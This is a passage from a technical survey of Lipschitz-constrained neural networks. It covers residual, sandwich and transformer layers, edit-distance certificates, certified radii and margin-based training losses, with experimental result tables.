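whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. The general rule for residual blocks gives only 1 + 2 = 3, because it allows the second term to add to the change in x. The slope inequality rules this out. The condition on T is also necessary in this example, since T = 1/2 gives x − 4ReLU(x), which has slope −3 for positive x.

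In higher dimensions, if W is a single column w of length 1 and T = 1, the layer leaves one side of the plane wᵀx + b = 0 unchanged and reflects the other side onto it. Like folding a sheet of paper, this never moves two points further apart.

### Earlier layers as choices of T

The same condition on T also makes the linear layer WT^(−1/2)x + b 1-Lipschitz, by the calculation used for AOL. Araujo and colleagues show that several earlier designs differ only in their choice of T:

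| Choice of T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖²I | Spectral normalization | Convex potential layer (CPL) |
| I, with WᵀW = I | Orthogonal layer | x − 2W ReLU(Wᵀx + b) |
| Tᵢ = Σⱼ \|(WᵀW)ᵢⱼ\| | AOL | Residual version of AOL |
| Tᵢ = Σⱼ \|(WᵀW)ᵢⱼ\| qⱼ/qᵢ | Rescaled version of AOL | SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) |

Meunier and colleagues derived the convex potential layer from dynamical systems in 2022. The layer is one step of gradient descent, with step size 2/‖W‖², on the convex function ½ Σᵢ ReLU((Wᵀx + b)ᵢ)². The slopes of this function's gradient lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so a step of this size never increases the distance between two points, by the same argument as in the section on integral quadratic constraints.

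Training an SLL adjusts the positive numbers qᵢ along with the weights. If WᵀW has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), equal values of q give T the entries 5 and 2, while q = (1, 2) gives 6 and 1.5. Both choices satisfy the condition, but q = (1, 2) makes the second neuron's effect stronger and the first's weaker. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 105 seconds for an SLL network with 236 million parameters and 163 seconds for a CPL network of the same size, because the CPL must estimate ‖W‖.

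The first SLL program contained a mistake that could make the proven bound fail. To avoid dividing by zero, the code used qⱼ/(qᵢ + 10⁻⁶) instead of qⱼ/qᵢ. For a single neuron with W = 1, this makes T = q/(q + 10⁻⁶). If training lowers q to 10⁻⁶, T is 1/2 and the layer triples differences between positive inputs, as in the example above. After another group noticed the problem, Araujo and colleagues published a correction that replaces each qᵢ with its exponential, which is never zero, and revised their reported certified accuracies.

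SLLs are also used outside classification. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) uses them to represent the distance from a point to a shape, which cannot change by more than the point moves. Residual layers have as many outputs as inputs, so the network first pads each point's coordinates with zeros to match the layers' width.

Araujo and colleagues also give an LMI for layers of the more general form Hx + Gφ(Wᵀx + b). Setting H = I and G = −2WT⁻¹ gives the condition on T, and setting H = 0 gives a version of the condition that Fazlyab and colleagues use for one hidden layer. The equations have the same structure as the loops that Lur'e and Postnikov studied, with each layer corresponding to one time step.

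### The sandwich layer

Requiring every layer to be 1-Lipschitz can exclude networks whose overall Lipschitz constant is 1. The standard network for |x| has two weight matrices of norm √2, so a rule that limits each weight matrix to norm 1 forbids it, although LipSDP proves that its constant is 1. Wang and Manchester's sandwich layer removes this restriction. It computes

√2 AᵀΨ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bu + b),

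where u is the input, φ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. An extended Cayley transform produces A and B from free parameters.

The proof again uses the slope inequality. Let δw be the change in the activation's output, and let p = √2 BᵀΨδw. Because AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared change in the layer's output is 2‖Ψδw‖² − ‖p‖². The slope inequality, weighted by Ψ², gives 2‖Ψδw‖² ≤ 2δuᵀp. The squared change is therefore at most

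2δuᵀp − ‖p‖² = ‖δu‖² − ‖δu − p‖² ≤ ‖δu‖².

To obtain |x|, let Ψ = I, let B be the column (1, −1)/√2, and let every entry of the 2-by-2 matrix A be 1/2. The layer turns x into (|x|, |x|)/√2, and an output row (1, 1)/√2 adds these to give |x|. Multiplying adjacent matrices gives the standard network, whose weight matrices have norm √2.

Wang and Manchester prove in general that a feedforward network satisfies the LipSDP condition for a given bound if and only if we can write it as a chain of sandwich layers with suitable scaling at the two ends. Training can therefore reach every network that LipSDP could certify for that bound, and only those networks, without solving an SDP. For instance, the standard form of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but training with a bound of 1 cannot reach it because LipSDP gives it a bound of 2.

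To see how much of the allowed steepness each design can use, Wang and Manchester fitted networks with eight hidden layers to a square wave. Its jumps are infinitely steep, so the best fit uses the full slope that the bound permits. The table gives the steepest slope they found in each network as a percentage of the bound:

| Lipschitz bound | AOL | Orthogonal | SLL | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
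| 1 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 72.8 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 47.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 94.0 |

In the sandwich network with a bound of 1, the product of the weight matrices' norms was 65.9.

Sandwich networks use the Cayley transform, which requires matrix inverses, but they can be smaller than SLL networks and train faster. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, a sandwich network with 12 million parameters took 23 seconds per epoch. An SLL network with 118 million parameters took 121 seconds per epoch and classified fewer test images correctly.

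Wang and Manchester also found that a moderate bound can improve accuracy on unperturbed test images. With a well-chosen bound, every design except AOL classified more of these images correctly than a network trained without a bound, but accuracy fell if the bound was too small. Sandwich networks with bounds of 100 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100 got below the unconstrained network's final test error in less than half as many epochs.

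### Which functions 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

If a ReLU network's weight matrices all have norm at most 1, it cannot compute |x|, even on a short interval around zero. No layer can enlarge a change in x, and |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so no layer can shrink a change either. A ReLU that is off discards any change in its input, so every first-layer neuron that responds to x must be on over the whole interval. That makes the first layer a linear map plus a constant. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the network's graph would have to be a straight line, unlike that of |x|. Dividing the two weight matrices of the standard network for |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), by their norms gives |x|/2.

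Anil, Lucas and Grosse studied this obstacle in 2019 and proposed replacing ReLU with GroupSort, the sorting activation from the previous section. Sorting preserves the length of a small change to its input. With MaxMin, a network can compute |x| using two matrices of norm 1. The first turns x into (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin sorts this in descending order to give (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second matrix, the row (1, −1)/√2, turns the result into |x|. The absolute-value activation in LipNeXt is equally expressive. To sort a pair (a, b) with it, a network rotates the pair by 45 degrees to get (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, takes the absolute value of the second number, and rotates back to get the larger and the smaller of a and b.

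Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with suitably constrained weights can come arbitrarily close to any function with the same Lipschitz bound. The proof uses sorting to compute the larger or smaller of two functions that the networks can already represent. But the proof measures an input's size by its largest coordinate, and Brau and colleagues caution that the result does not immediately carry over to Euclidean length.

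Residual connections remove the obstacle without replacing ReLU, as in the layer that computes −|x|. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region. Brau and colleagues say the question is still open for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier with many classes. These theorems put no limit on the size of the network, and they don't guarantee that training will find a good approximation.

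The activation limits which layers can be used. GroupSort violates the slope inequality, so it cannot replace ReLU in the proof for SLLs. GroupSort does work with spectral normalization, orthogonal matrices and AOL, which require only that the activation be 1-Lipschitz.

### The norm-product bound as an inductive bias

Kuang and colleagues question whether training needs a more elaborate bound than the product of the layers' norms. They accept that this product is often far too high a bound for networks trained without it, but argue that it becomes tight if training penalizes it. Many settings of a network's weights usually compute nearly the same function, and the penalty gives training a built-in preference, or inductive bias, for those with a small product.

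They prove this for a chain of square matrices without activations whose product is the identity. The norm-product bound is exact if and only if it is as small as possible, which happens when every matrix has equal singular values. Penalized training can turn the two matrices from the first section, which undo each other, into identity matrices. This lowers the bound from 4 to 1 without changing the function.

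With ReLU, a large product can persist for other reasons. The function ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, but its norm-product bound is a million. Kuang and colleagues therefore replace each activation with a pair, cos v and sin v. When v changes slightly, the point (cos v, sin v) moves along a circle by the same distance, so the activation never discards a small change. The pair also makes biases unnecessary, since

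sin(v + b) = cos(b) sin(v) + sin(b) cos(v).

The shift b becomes part of the weights and affects their norms. For example, if two sine neurons cancel because their biases differ by half a period, the resulting weights add up to zero.

To reach a target bound L, they minimize the loss plus μK, where K is the current norm-product bound. They periodically multiply μ by K/L, so μ grows when K exceeds L and shrinks when K is below L. K can exceed L during training, so they count only the steps at which K is at most L, where the target bound is proved to hold.

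They compared this with other designs on MNIST, at ten target bounds from 10 to 100. The table shows the training loss at four of them:

| Bound L | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU with penalty | Cosine–sine with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 35.9 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
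| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cosine–sine network had the lowest loss at the seven largest bounds, and CPL had the lowest at the three smallest. At a bound of 100, the penalized ReLU network had a lower loss than the sandwich network, which supports the claim that training can remove much of the slack. At a bound of 10, however, its loss was more than seven times the sandwich network's, so the penalty alone was not enough there. These differences had little practical effect on this easy task, since every method classified 98.05 to 98.79 percent of the test images correctly at every bound.

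The advantage was clearer in a second MNIST experiment with autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Kuang and colleagues required each network to be 1-Lipschitz in a norm learned during training. The cosine–sine network's reconstruction error was 12 to 24 percent lower than that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. None of the other Lipschitz-constrained networks, including sandwich, SLL and MaxMin networks, improved on the linear method by more than about half a percent.

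## Attention and transformers

The bounds so far apply to layers that multiply their input by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain attention layers, whose weights depend on the input. Because of this dependence, standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

A transformer cuts a text or an image into pieces called tokens and represents each one by a vector, its embedding. For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the token's vector by three weight matrices. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of these exponentials. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values.

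### Why the constant is infinite

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the constant is infinite. To see why, let there be three one-dimensional tokens, 0, a and −a, with all weight matrices equal to 1 and unscaled scores. The first token's scores are all zero, so its attention weights are 1/3 each and its output is 0.

Now move the first token from 0 to a small number ε. Its scores become approximately 0, aε and −aε, and its weights become approximately 1/3, (1 + aε)/3 and (1 − aε)/3. The output is then

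ε/3 + a(1 + aε)/3 − a(1 − aε)/3 = (1/3 + 2a²/3) ε.

The sensitivity is 67 at a = 10 and grows without limit as a increases. The other tokens contribute one factor of a when they multiply the change in the scores and a second when they multiply the change in the weights. Kim and colleagues show that for N tokens, the sensitivity at zero is 1/N plus a multiple of the tokens' variance. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not make the sensitivity bounded.

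*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, and measures values of up to 0.4999 on attention scores from the language model GPT-2. Attention's infinite Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't come from softmax. The plain gain of attention is also finite. In the example, each output is an average of the tokens, so it can't be larger than the largest token. In this respect attention resembles x sin(x²) from the first section, which has gain 1 but an infinite Lipschitz constant.

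### Bounded inputs and layer normalization

If no token vector is longer than R, the variance is bounded, and so is the Lipschitz constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for a fixed R the constant grows at most like √n, where n is the number of tokens. The square root appears, for example, when every token puts nearly all its weight on the first one. A change of length δ in the first token's value then reaches all n outputs, and the combined change has length about √n δ. Because the scores are bounded, no single token can receive most of the weight in a very long sequence. The constant then stops growing with n, but it can be exponential in R².

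Attention is less sensitive on typical inputs. In the pretrained transformers BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues found that the local Lipschitz constant grew like n^(1/4) on real text, although they could construct inputs for which it grew like √n. High sensitivity also requires a particular arrangement of tokens. In the example with a = 10, changing the first token from 0 to 1 shifts nearly all its weight to the token at 10 and reduces its sensitivity to its own position from 67 to about 0.009.

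Most transformers keep the inputs of attention bounded through layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. With 768 entries per token, every normalized token has a length of about 27.7, before the layer applies its learned scale and shift. But the division can greatly amplify small differences. For example, normalization turns (0.001, 0) into (1, −1) and (0, 0.001) into (−1, 1), which increases the distance between them 2,000-fold.

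Whether layer normalization is Lipschitz depends on whether its formula includes ε, a small constant that programs usually add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) omits ε and concludes that layer normalization is not Lipschitz, because its gain goes to infinity as the standard deviation goes to zero. Kim and colleagues call it Lipschitz. With ε, the gain is at most 1/√ε, or 316 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵. This bound is finite, but multiplying it across a chain of 24 such layers gives about 10⁶⁰.

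### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replace the inner product with a negative squared distance, so that each token gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys are closest to its query. In the three-token example, the first token's scores become 0, −a² and −a². At a = 10, it gives the distant tokens almost no weight, and its sensitivity is almost exactly 1. The highest sensitivity for any a is about 1.65.

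Queries and keys must use the same weight matrix for the Lipschitz constant to be finite. The bound then depends on the weights and the number of tokens, but not on the magnitude of the tokens. For one-dimensional tokens and weights of 1, the bound is about 2.9 for three tokens and 18.7 for a thousand when changes are measured by their largest entry. When changes are measured by Euclidean length, the bound grows faster with the number of tokens N, roughly like √N log N.

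To measure the cost, Kim and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next character of English text, using a fixed learning rate. In one version, they also divided each attention layer by its bound to make its Lipschitz constant at most 1. The table gives the loss on test text, where lower is better:

| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
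| Distance | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| Distance, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

With up to 8 layers, both alternatives did worse than standard attention at the same depth. But standard attention failed to train beyond 10 layers under these conditions, while both alternatives trained with up to 18. With the extra layers, the distance version did better than standard attention, and the version divided by its bound came close. The bound was useful for stable training and for making layers invertible, but it could not certify a prediction because it applied only to the attention layers.

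### Replacing every component

LipsFormer is an image classifier in which Qi and colleagues replaced each part of a transformer that could make training unstable:

- CenterNorm subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.
- Attention compares queries and keys after scaling them to a length of almost 1.
- Residual blocks compute x + αf(x), where α starts at a small value such as 0.1 or 0.2.
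- Each weight matrix starts with spectral norm 1.

A version with 24 million parameters classified 83.5 percent of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 82.7 percent for CSwin, the transformer it was based on. When Qi and colleagues put back either layer normalization or inner-product attention, training failed.

They also prove a bound for the whole network. If there are M residual blocks, α = 1/M and no block's inner function has a constant above κ, then the network's constant is at most

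(1 + κ/M)^M ≤ e^κ.

This bound does not grow with depth, but κ can be very large. The bound for one attention layer contains the term 2N(N − 1)/√ε for N tokens, where ε now prevents division by zero when a query or key is rescaled. With 50 tokens, ε = 0.01 and all other factors equal to 1, the layer's bound is about 51,000, so e^κ has more than 22,000 digits. The weights are also free to grow after training starts. The design made training more stable but did not give a useful certificate.

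### Limiting the weights throughout training

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limit the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They use an optimizer called Muon, whose updates have a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate η. With Muon, even ordinary weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, strictly limits the norm. Once the norm reaches 1/λ, it can't grow further, because the decay lowers it by η and the update raises it by at most η. Their strongest methods either divide each matrix by its spectral norm or reduce only the singular values that exceed a chosen limit.

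They remove layer normalization and replace each residual sum with a weighted average of the block's input and output. Attention's constant depends on the size of the tokens, so they first bound that size at each layer, then combine the layers' constants to get the overall bound. They measure size as the root mean square (RMS) of a token's entries and take the maximum over tokens.

A model with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, had a proved bound below 2 and predicted 60 percent of characters correctly. Its loss was lower than that of a larger standard model, though that model may not have been tuned carefully. Models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, needed far larger bounds to be accurate:

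| Model | Limit on weight norms | Proved bound | Next token correct | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer design | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the standard one. The same design failed to train without any limit on the weights.

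A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that it is loose because the activations stay small, but this is weak evidence, since a function with small outputs can still be very sensitive, as attention shows. Even the bound of 10 is too large to be much use. If every embedding moves by an RMS distance of 0.01, the scores for the next token move by an RMS distance of at most 0.1. With about 50,000 possible tokens, this allows a single score to change by about 22. The Shakespeare model has a bound of 2 and chooses among only 65 characters, so the same calculation allows a single score to change by only 0.16. This bound could therefore certify many predictions against tiny changes in the embeddings.

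Lipschitz bounds are harder to prove for transformers already in use. *BlockCert* (2025) tries to bound the total error from replacing a transformer's blocks with simpler approximations. If every block is 1-Lipschitz, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each block, but BlockCert has to assume this property because nobody can currently prove it for real models over all inputs. It certifies local bounds only for selected feedforward layers of TinyLlama, a small language model.

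Researchers have used Lipschitz bounds to certify the robustness of some vision transformers, as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes. But Brau and colleagues know of none with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

### Certificates for edited text

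A certificate for small changes in the embeddings guarantees little about text, because text changes by whole characters or words, not by tiny amounts as an image can. A small ball around a word's embedding may contain no other word, in which case the certificate covers only the original text. A larger ball may contain words with unrelated meanings and still leave out a harmless rewording. Inserting a letter also shifts everything after it, so two nearly identical texts can differ at many positions.

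The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. For example, the distance from "cat" to "chat" is 1. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives Lipschitz bounds with respect to this distance, using a method called LipsLev.

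The layers inside a network process sequences of vectors instead of characters, so LipsLev measures the distance between two such sequences as the smallest total change that turns one into the other. Inserting or deleting a vector counts as its norm, and replacing it counts as the distance between the old and new vectors. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant for this distance, and the product of these constants bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network.

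Suppose, for example, that character embeddings have length at most 1 and lie at most 1.5 apart, so that one edit changes the embedded sequence by at most 1.5. A convolution then combines neighbouring pairs of characters, using matrices with norms 0.4 and 0.2. Each input vector affects two outputs, so this layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Applying ReLU and summing the outputs over all positions do not increase the distance. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by length 1, one edit changes the difference between their scores by at most 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Two edits change it by at most 1.8, so a class that leads by 2 keeps its lead.

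Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested classifiers with one convolutional layer that read text character by character. They divided each layer by its constant during training. The table shows the percentage of test texts classified correctly, using the version with the most certificates at two edits:

| Dataset | Original text | Certified, one edit | Exhaustive check, one edit | Certified, two edits |
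|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 38.8 | 62.1 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 69.7 | 18.7 | 45.2 | 1.8 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 69.6 | 28.7 | 61.0 | 6.8 |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 75.3 |

The exhaustive check runs the classifier on every text one edit away, sometimes more than 85,000 texts. It took about 29 seconds per AG-News example, compared with 0.01 seconds for LipsLev. The gap between the two columns is the share of predictions that are robust but that the Lipschitz bound fails to certify. The constraint also makes the classifier less accurate. On SST-2 validation data, an ordinarily trained network of the same type reached 87.2 percent accuracy but had no certified predictions, while the constrained one reached 66.6 percent, compared with 55.7 percent for always guessing the more common class.

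LipsLev does not cover transformers. Besides attention's infinite Lipschitz constant, Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite tokenizers, which group characters into tokens, as an obstacle. A single edit can change how a tokenizer divides a word, and no one has a Lipschitz bound for tokenization. Transformers that read individual characters avoid tokenizers but perform poorly on some classification tasks.

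Randomized smoothing can also certify a transformer's robustness, because it treats the classifier as a black box. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies robustness in edit distance by classifying many copies of a text with random tokens deleted and taking the most common answer. If each token has a 90 percent chance of deletion, an inserted token is missing from 90 percent of the copies, so it can change a class's share of the votes by at most 10 percentage points. This certificate requires many runs of the classifier and holds only with high probability. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, but its certificates cover only token replacements.

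## From a Lipschitz bound to a certified prediction

A classifier's prediction cannot change until another class makes up the margin, the lead of the top score over the next highest. A Lipschitz bound on the scores therefore gives a certified radius. If a network's scores have Lipschitz bound L and the margin at some input is M, no perturbation of Euclidean length below

M / (√2 L)

can change the predicted class.

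To prove this, perturb the input by δ, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the scores of the predicted class and any other class. The predicted class led by at least M before, so it now leads by at least M − |a| − |b|. The vector of score changes has length at most L‖δ‖, and a and b are two of its entries, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under this constraint, |a| + |b| is at most √2 L‖δ‖, with equality when |a| = |b| = L‖δ‖/√2. This bound is less than M whenever ‖δ‖ is below the stated radius, so the predicted class keeps its lead.

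The √2 appears because L‖δ‖ bounds the combined change in the two scores, measured in the Euclidean norm. If only one score could change, the factor would be 1, and if both could change by the full L‖δ‖ at the same time, it would be 2. Brau and colleagues give the factor for other norms. For example, it is 2 when we measure changes by their largest entry, because both scores can then change by the full amount.

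Suppose the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4 and L = 1. The margin is 0.7 and the radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. At worst, a perturbation of this length lowers the first score by 0.35 and raises the second by 0.35, so they tie at 2.75.

The certified radius can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. For example, suppose a classifier gives one class the score |x| and the other a constant score of 1. At x = 3 the margin is 2, and the pair of scores has Lipschitz constant 1, so the theorem gives a radius of 1.41. The prediction changes at x = 1, a distance of 2. The certified radius is smaller because the theorem allows for a rise in the second score, although that score is constant.

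We can avoid this loss by bounding the difference between the two scores directly. The difference |x| − 1 has Lipschitz constant 1, which gives the exact radius of 2. With the norm-product bound of 2 for |x|, the same calculation gives only 1. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* applies this idea to the last layer of a network. If w_y and w_j are the weight vectors of two classes, and the layers before the last have Lipschitz bound L′, the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz bound L′‖w_y − w_j‖. The certified radius is the smallest over all rival classes, and the class that gives it need not be the runner-up.

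A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same on every nearby image, but it doesn't use the true label, so the prediction may be wrong. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, a certificate for that image guarantees the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only certified images that the network classifies correctly. It is a lower bound on the share of images that are robust at the stated radius. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on that share, because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed.

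### Why a good bound is not enough

Multiplying all the scores by 10 does not enlarge the radius. In the example above, the margin would rise from 0.7 to 7, but L would rise from 1 to 10. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by a constant to make its stated confidence more accurate, also leaves every certified radius the same.

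A tighter Lipschitz bound enlarges the certified radius, but only up to the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Brau and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-56 on one CIFAR-10 image. The margin was 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. Any valid Lipschitz bound for this network must therefore be at least 10.2/(0.07√2), or about 103, and no method can certify a radius above about 0.07 for that image. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

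*Lipschitz-Margin Training* separates the two causes of small certificates in a small convolutional network for 28-by-28-pixel images. After ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012. The computed Lipschitz bound was about 40 times the steepest gradient that a search found, so using the exact Lipschitz constant would have raised the median radius to at most about 0.5. After training with the loss described below, the bound was only 1.42 times the steepest gradient found, and the median radius was 1.02. Training with this loss had both tightened the bound and moved the boundary between classes further from the images.

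In principle, a global Lipschitz bound can certify every example if the classes are well separated. Suppose examples of different classes lie at least 2ε apart, and let the score of each class be minus the distance to the nearest example of that class. At each example, the score of the correct class then exceeds every other score by at least 2ε. Each score has Lipschitz constant 1, so the difference between two scores has constant at most 2, and the classifier certifies every example at radius ε. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a global bound is enough for data separated in this way. It is difficult, however, to train a network that comes close to such a function and also classifies new images well.

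### Losses that enlarge the margin

One direct way to train for certificates is to use the hinge loss max(0, √2Lε − M), which penalizes every training image whose margin M is too small for a certificate at radius ε.

Lipschitz-margin training, from 2018, instead adds √2Lε to every score except that of the true class, then applies the usual loss. In the example with scores of 3.1 and 2.4, a target radius of 0.3 raises the second score to 2.82, and the true class still has the highest score. A target of 0.6 raises it to 3.25, so the image counts as misclassified in the loss. The program recomputes L as the weights change, so training can reduce the loss by enlarging the margin or by lowering L. The method adds about as much computation as one more image in each batch would. But if the target radius is too large, the loss is lowest for a network that gives every image the same scores.

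*Lipschitz-Margin Training* tested the loss on a 16-layer residual network for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Under an attack with perturbations of length 0.5, the network classified 55.1 percent of images correctly, compared with 21.0 percent after training with ordinary weight decay and 17.9 percent for a Parseval network. Accuracy without an attack fell from 98.3 to 96.4 percent. The Parseval network did poorly partly because its training constrained the weight matrices but not the batch normalization layers, which could scale the signal up again. Even with the new loss, the median certified radius on this larger network was only about 0.03.

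Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced GloRo networks in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. These networks have an extra class, ⊥, for abstaining. Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2Lε, and the network outputs ⊥ exactly when it cannot certify its prediction at radius ε. In the example, ⊥ scores 2.82 at radius 0.3, which is below the top class's score, and 3.25 at radius 0.6, which is above it. Training applies the usual loss to all the classes, including ⊥, which is never the correct label.

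GloRo training reduced the global Lipschitz bound by several orders of magnitude compared with standard training. The bound was still about 3 to 17 times a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. Even so, GloRo networks did better than networks trained with BCP, a method that uses local bounds. This suggests that the training objective can matter more than the tightness of the bound.

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) uses the extra class to certify a set of classes instead of a single one. If the three highest scores are 3.1, 3.0 and 1.0 and L = 1, the certified radius for the top class is only 0.07. But the two leading classes stay ahead of all others within a radius of 2/√2, or 1.41. This is useful if the two classes are, say, similar breeds of dog.

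A network cannot give every image a large certified radius. If two images belong to different classes and the network classifies both correctly, their certified radii cannot add up to more than the distance between them. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a related statistical argument, deriving a lower limit on the average margin loss over the training images. This limit tends to rise as L falls or the number of images grows.

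Some losses therefore concentrate on the margins that matter most. EMMA, a 2023 loss that LipNeXt also uses, adjusts the offset for each image according to its rival classes, so that training demands a large radius against the rivals that are actually close. The logit annealing loss of Lai and colleagues reduces the effort spent on images whose margins are already large. It is

−T (1 − p)^β log p,

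where p is the softmax probability of the true class after we subtract an offset from its score and divide all scores by a temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β fades as the image becomes safe. With β = 2, it is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0025 at p = 0.95.

On CIFAR-100, logit annealing raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.284. An earlier loss that rewards larger margins without limit reached 0.275, but it spread the radii less evenly and gave a few images very large ones. Logit annealing had a larger effect on ImageNet, where replacing only the loss of an existing network, LiResNet, raised certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 from 35.3 to 36.6 percent. Changes to the architecture and layers added one more percentage point.

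### Accuracy against robustness

Rescaling a finished network does not change its certified radii, but the Lipschitz bound L chosen before training has a large effect on them, because the usual cross-entropy loss depends on the scale of the scores. With two classes and L = 1, a certified radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) corresponds to a margin of 0.2 and a softmax probability of only 0.55, so the loss remains high and training keeps enlarging the margin. With L = 128, a margin of 5 already gives a probability of 0.993, although the certified radius is only 0.028. The loss is then so low that further training does little to enlarge the margin.

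Chiron and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 design on CIFAR-10 with different bounds. They also trained ordinary ResNet-18 networks without a bound. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, where the attack uses perturbations of length up to 0.5:

| Network | No perturbation | Certified at 36/255 | Under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
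| L = 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| Ordinary training | 93.0 | None | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | 87.0 | None | 61.9 |

A larger bound always made the network more accurate on unperturbed images. Certified accuracy peaked at L = 4, because a network with L = 1 misclassified too many images even without perturbations. At L = 128, almost no prediction had a certificate at 0.14, yet a third survived an attack with perturbations more than three times as large. Much of the remaining robustness apparently could not be proved from the bound.

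Chiron and colleagues' method, LiST, chooses L automatically. After each epoch it compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on held-out images, then lowers L if the network is overconfident and raises it if underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss shifted the balance towards robustness, with 76.9 percent accuracy and 63.1 percent certified at 36/255.

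### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

Hu and colleagues collected the following CIFAR-10 results for networks trained without extra images. All numbers except the parameter counts are percentages of test images.

| Network | Parameters | No perturbation | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| CPL (2022) | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 |
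| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |

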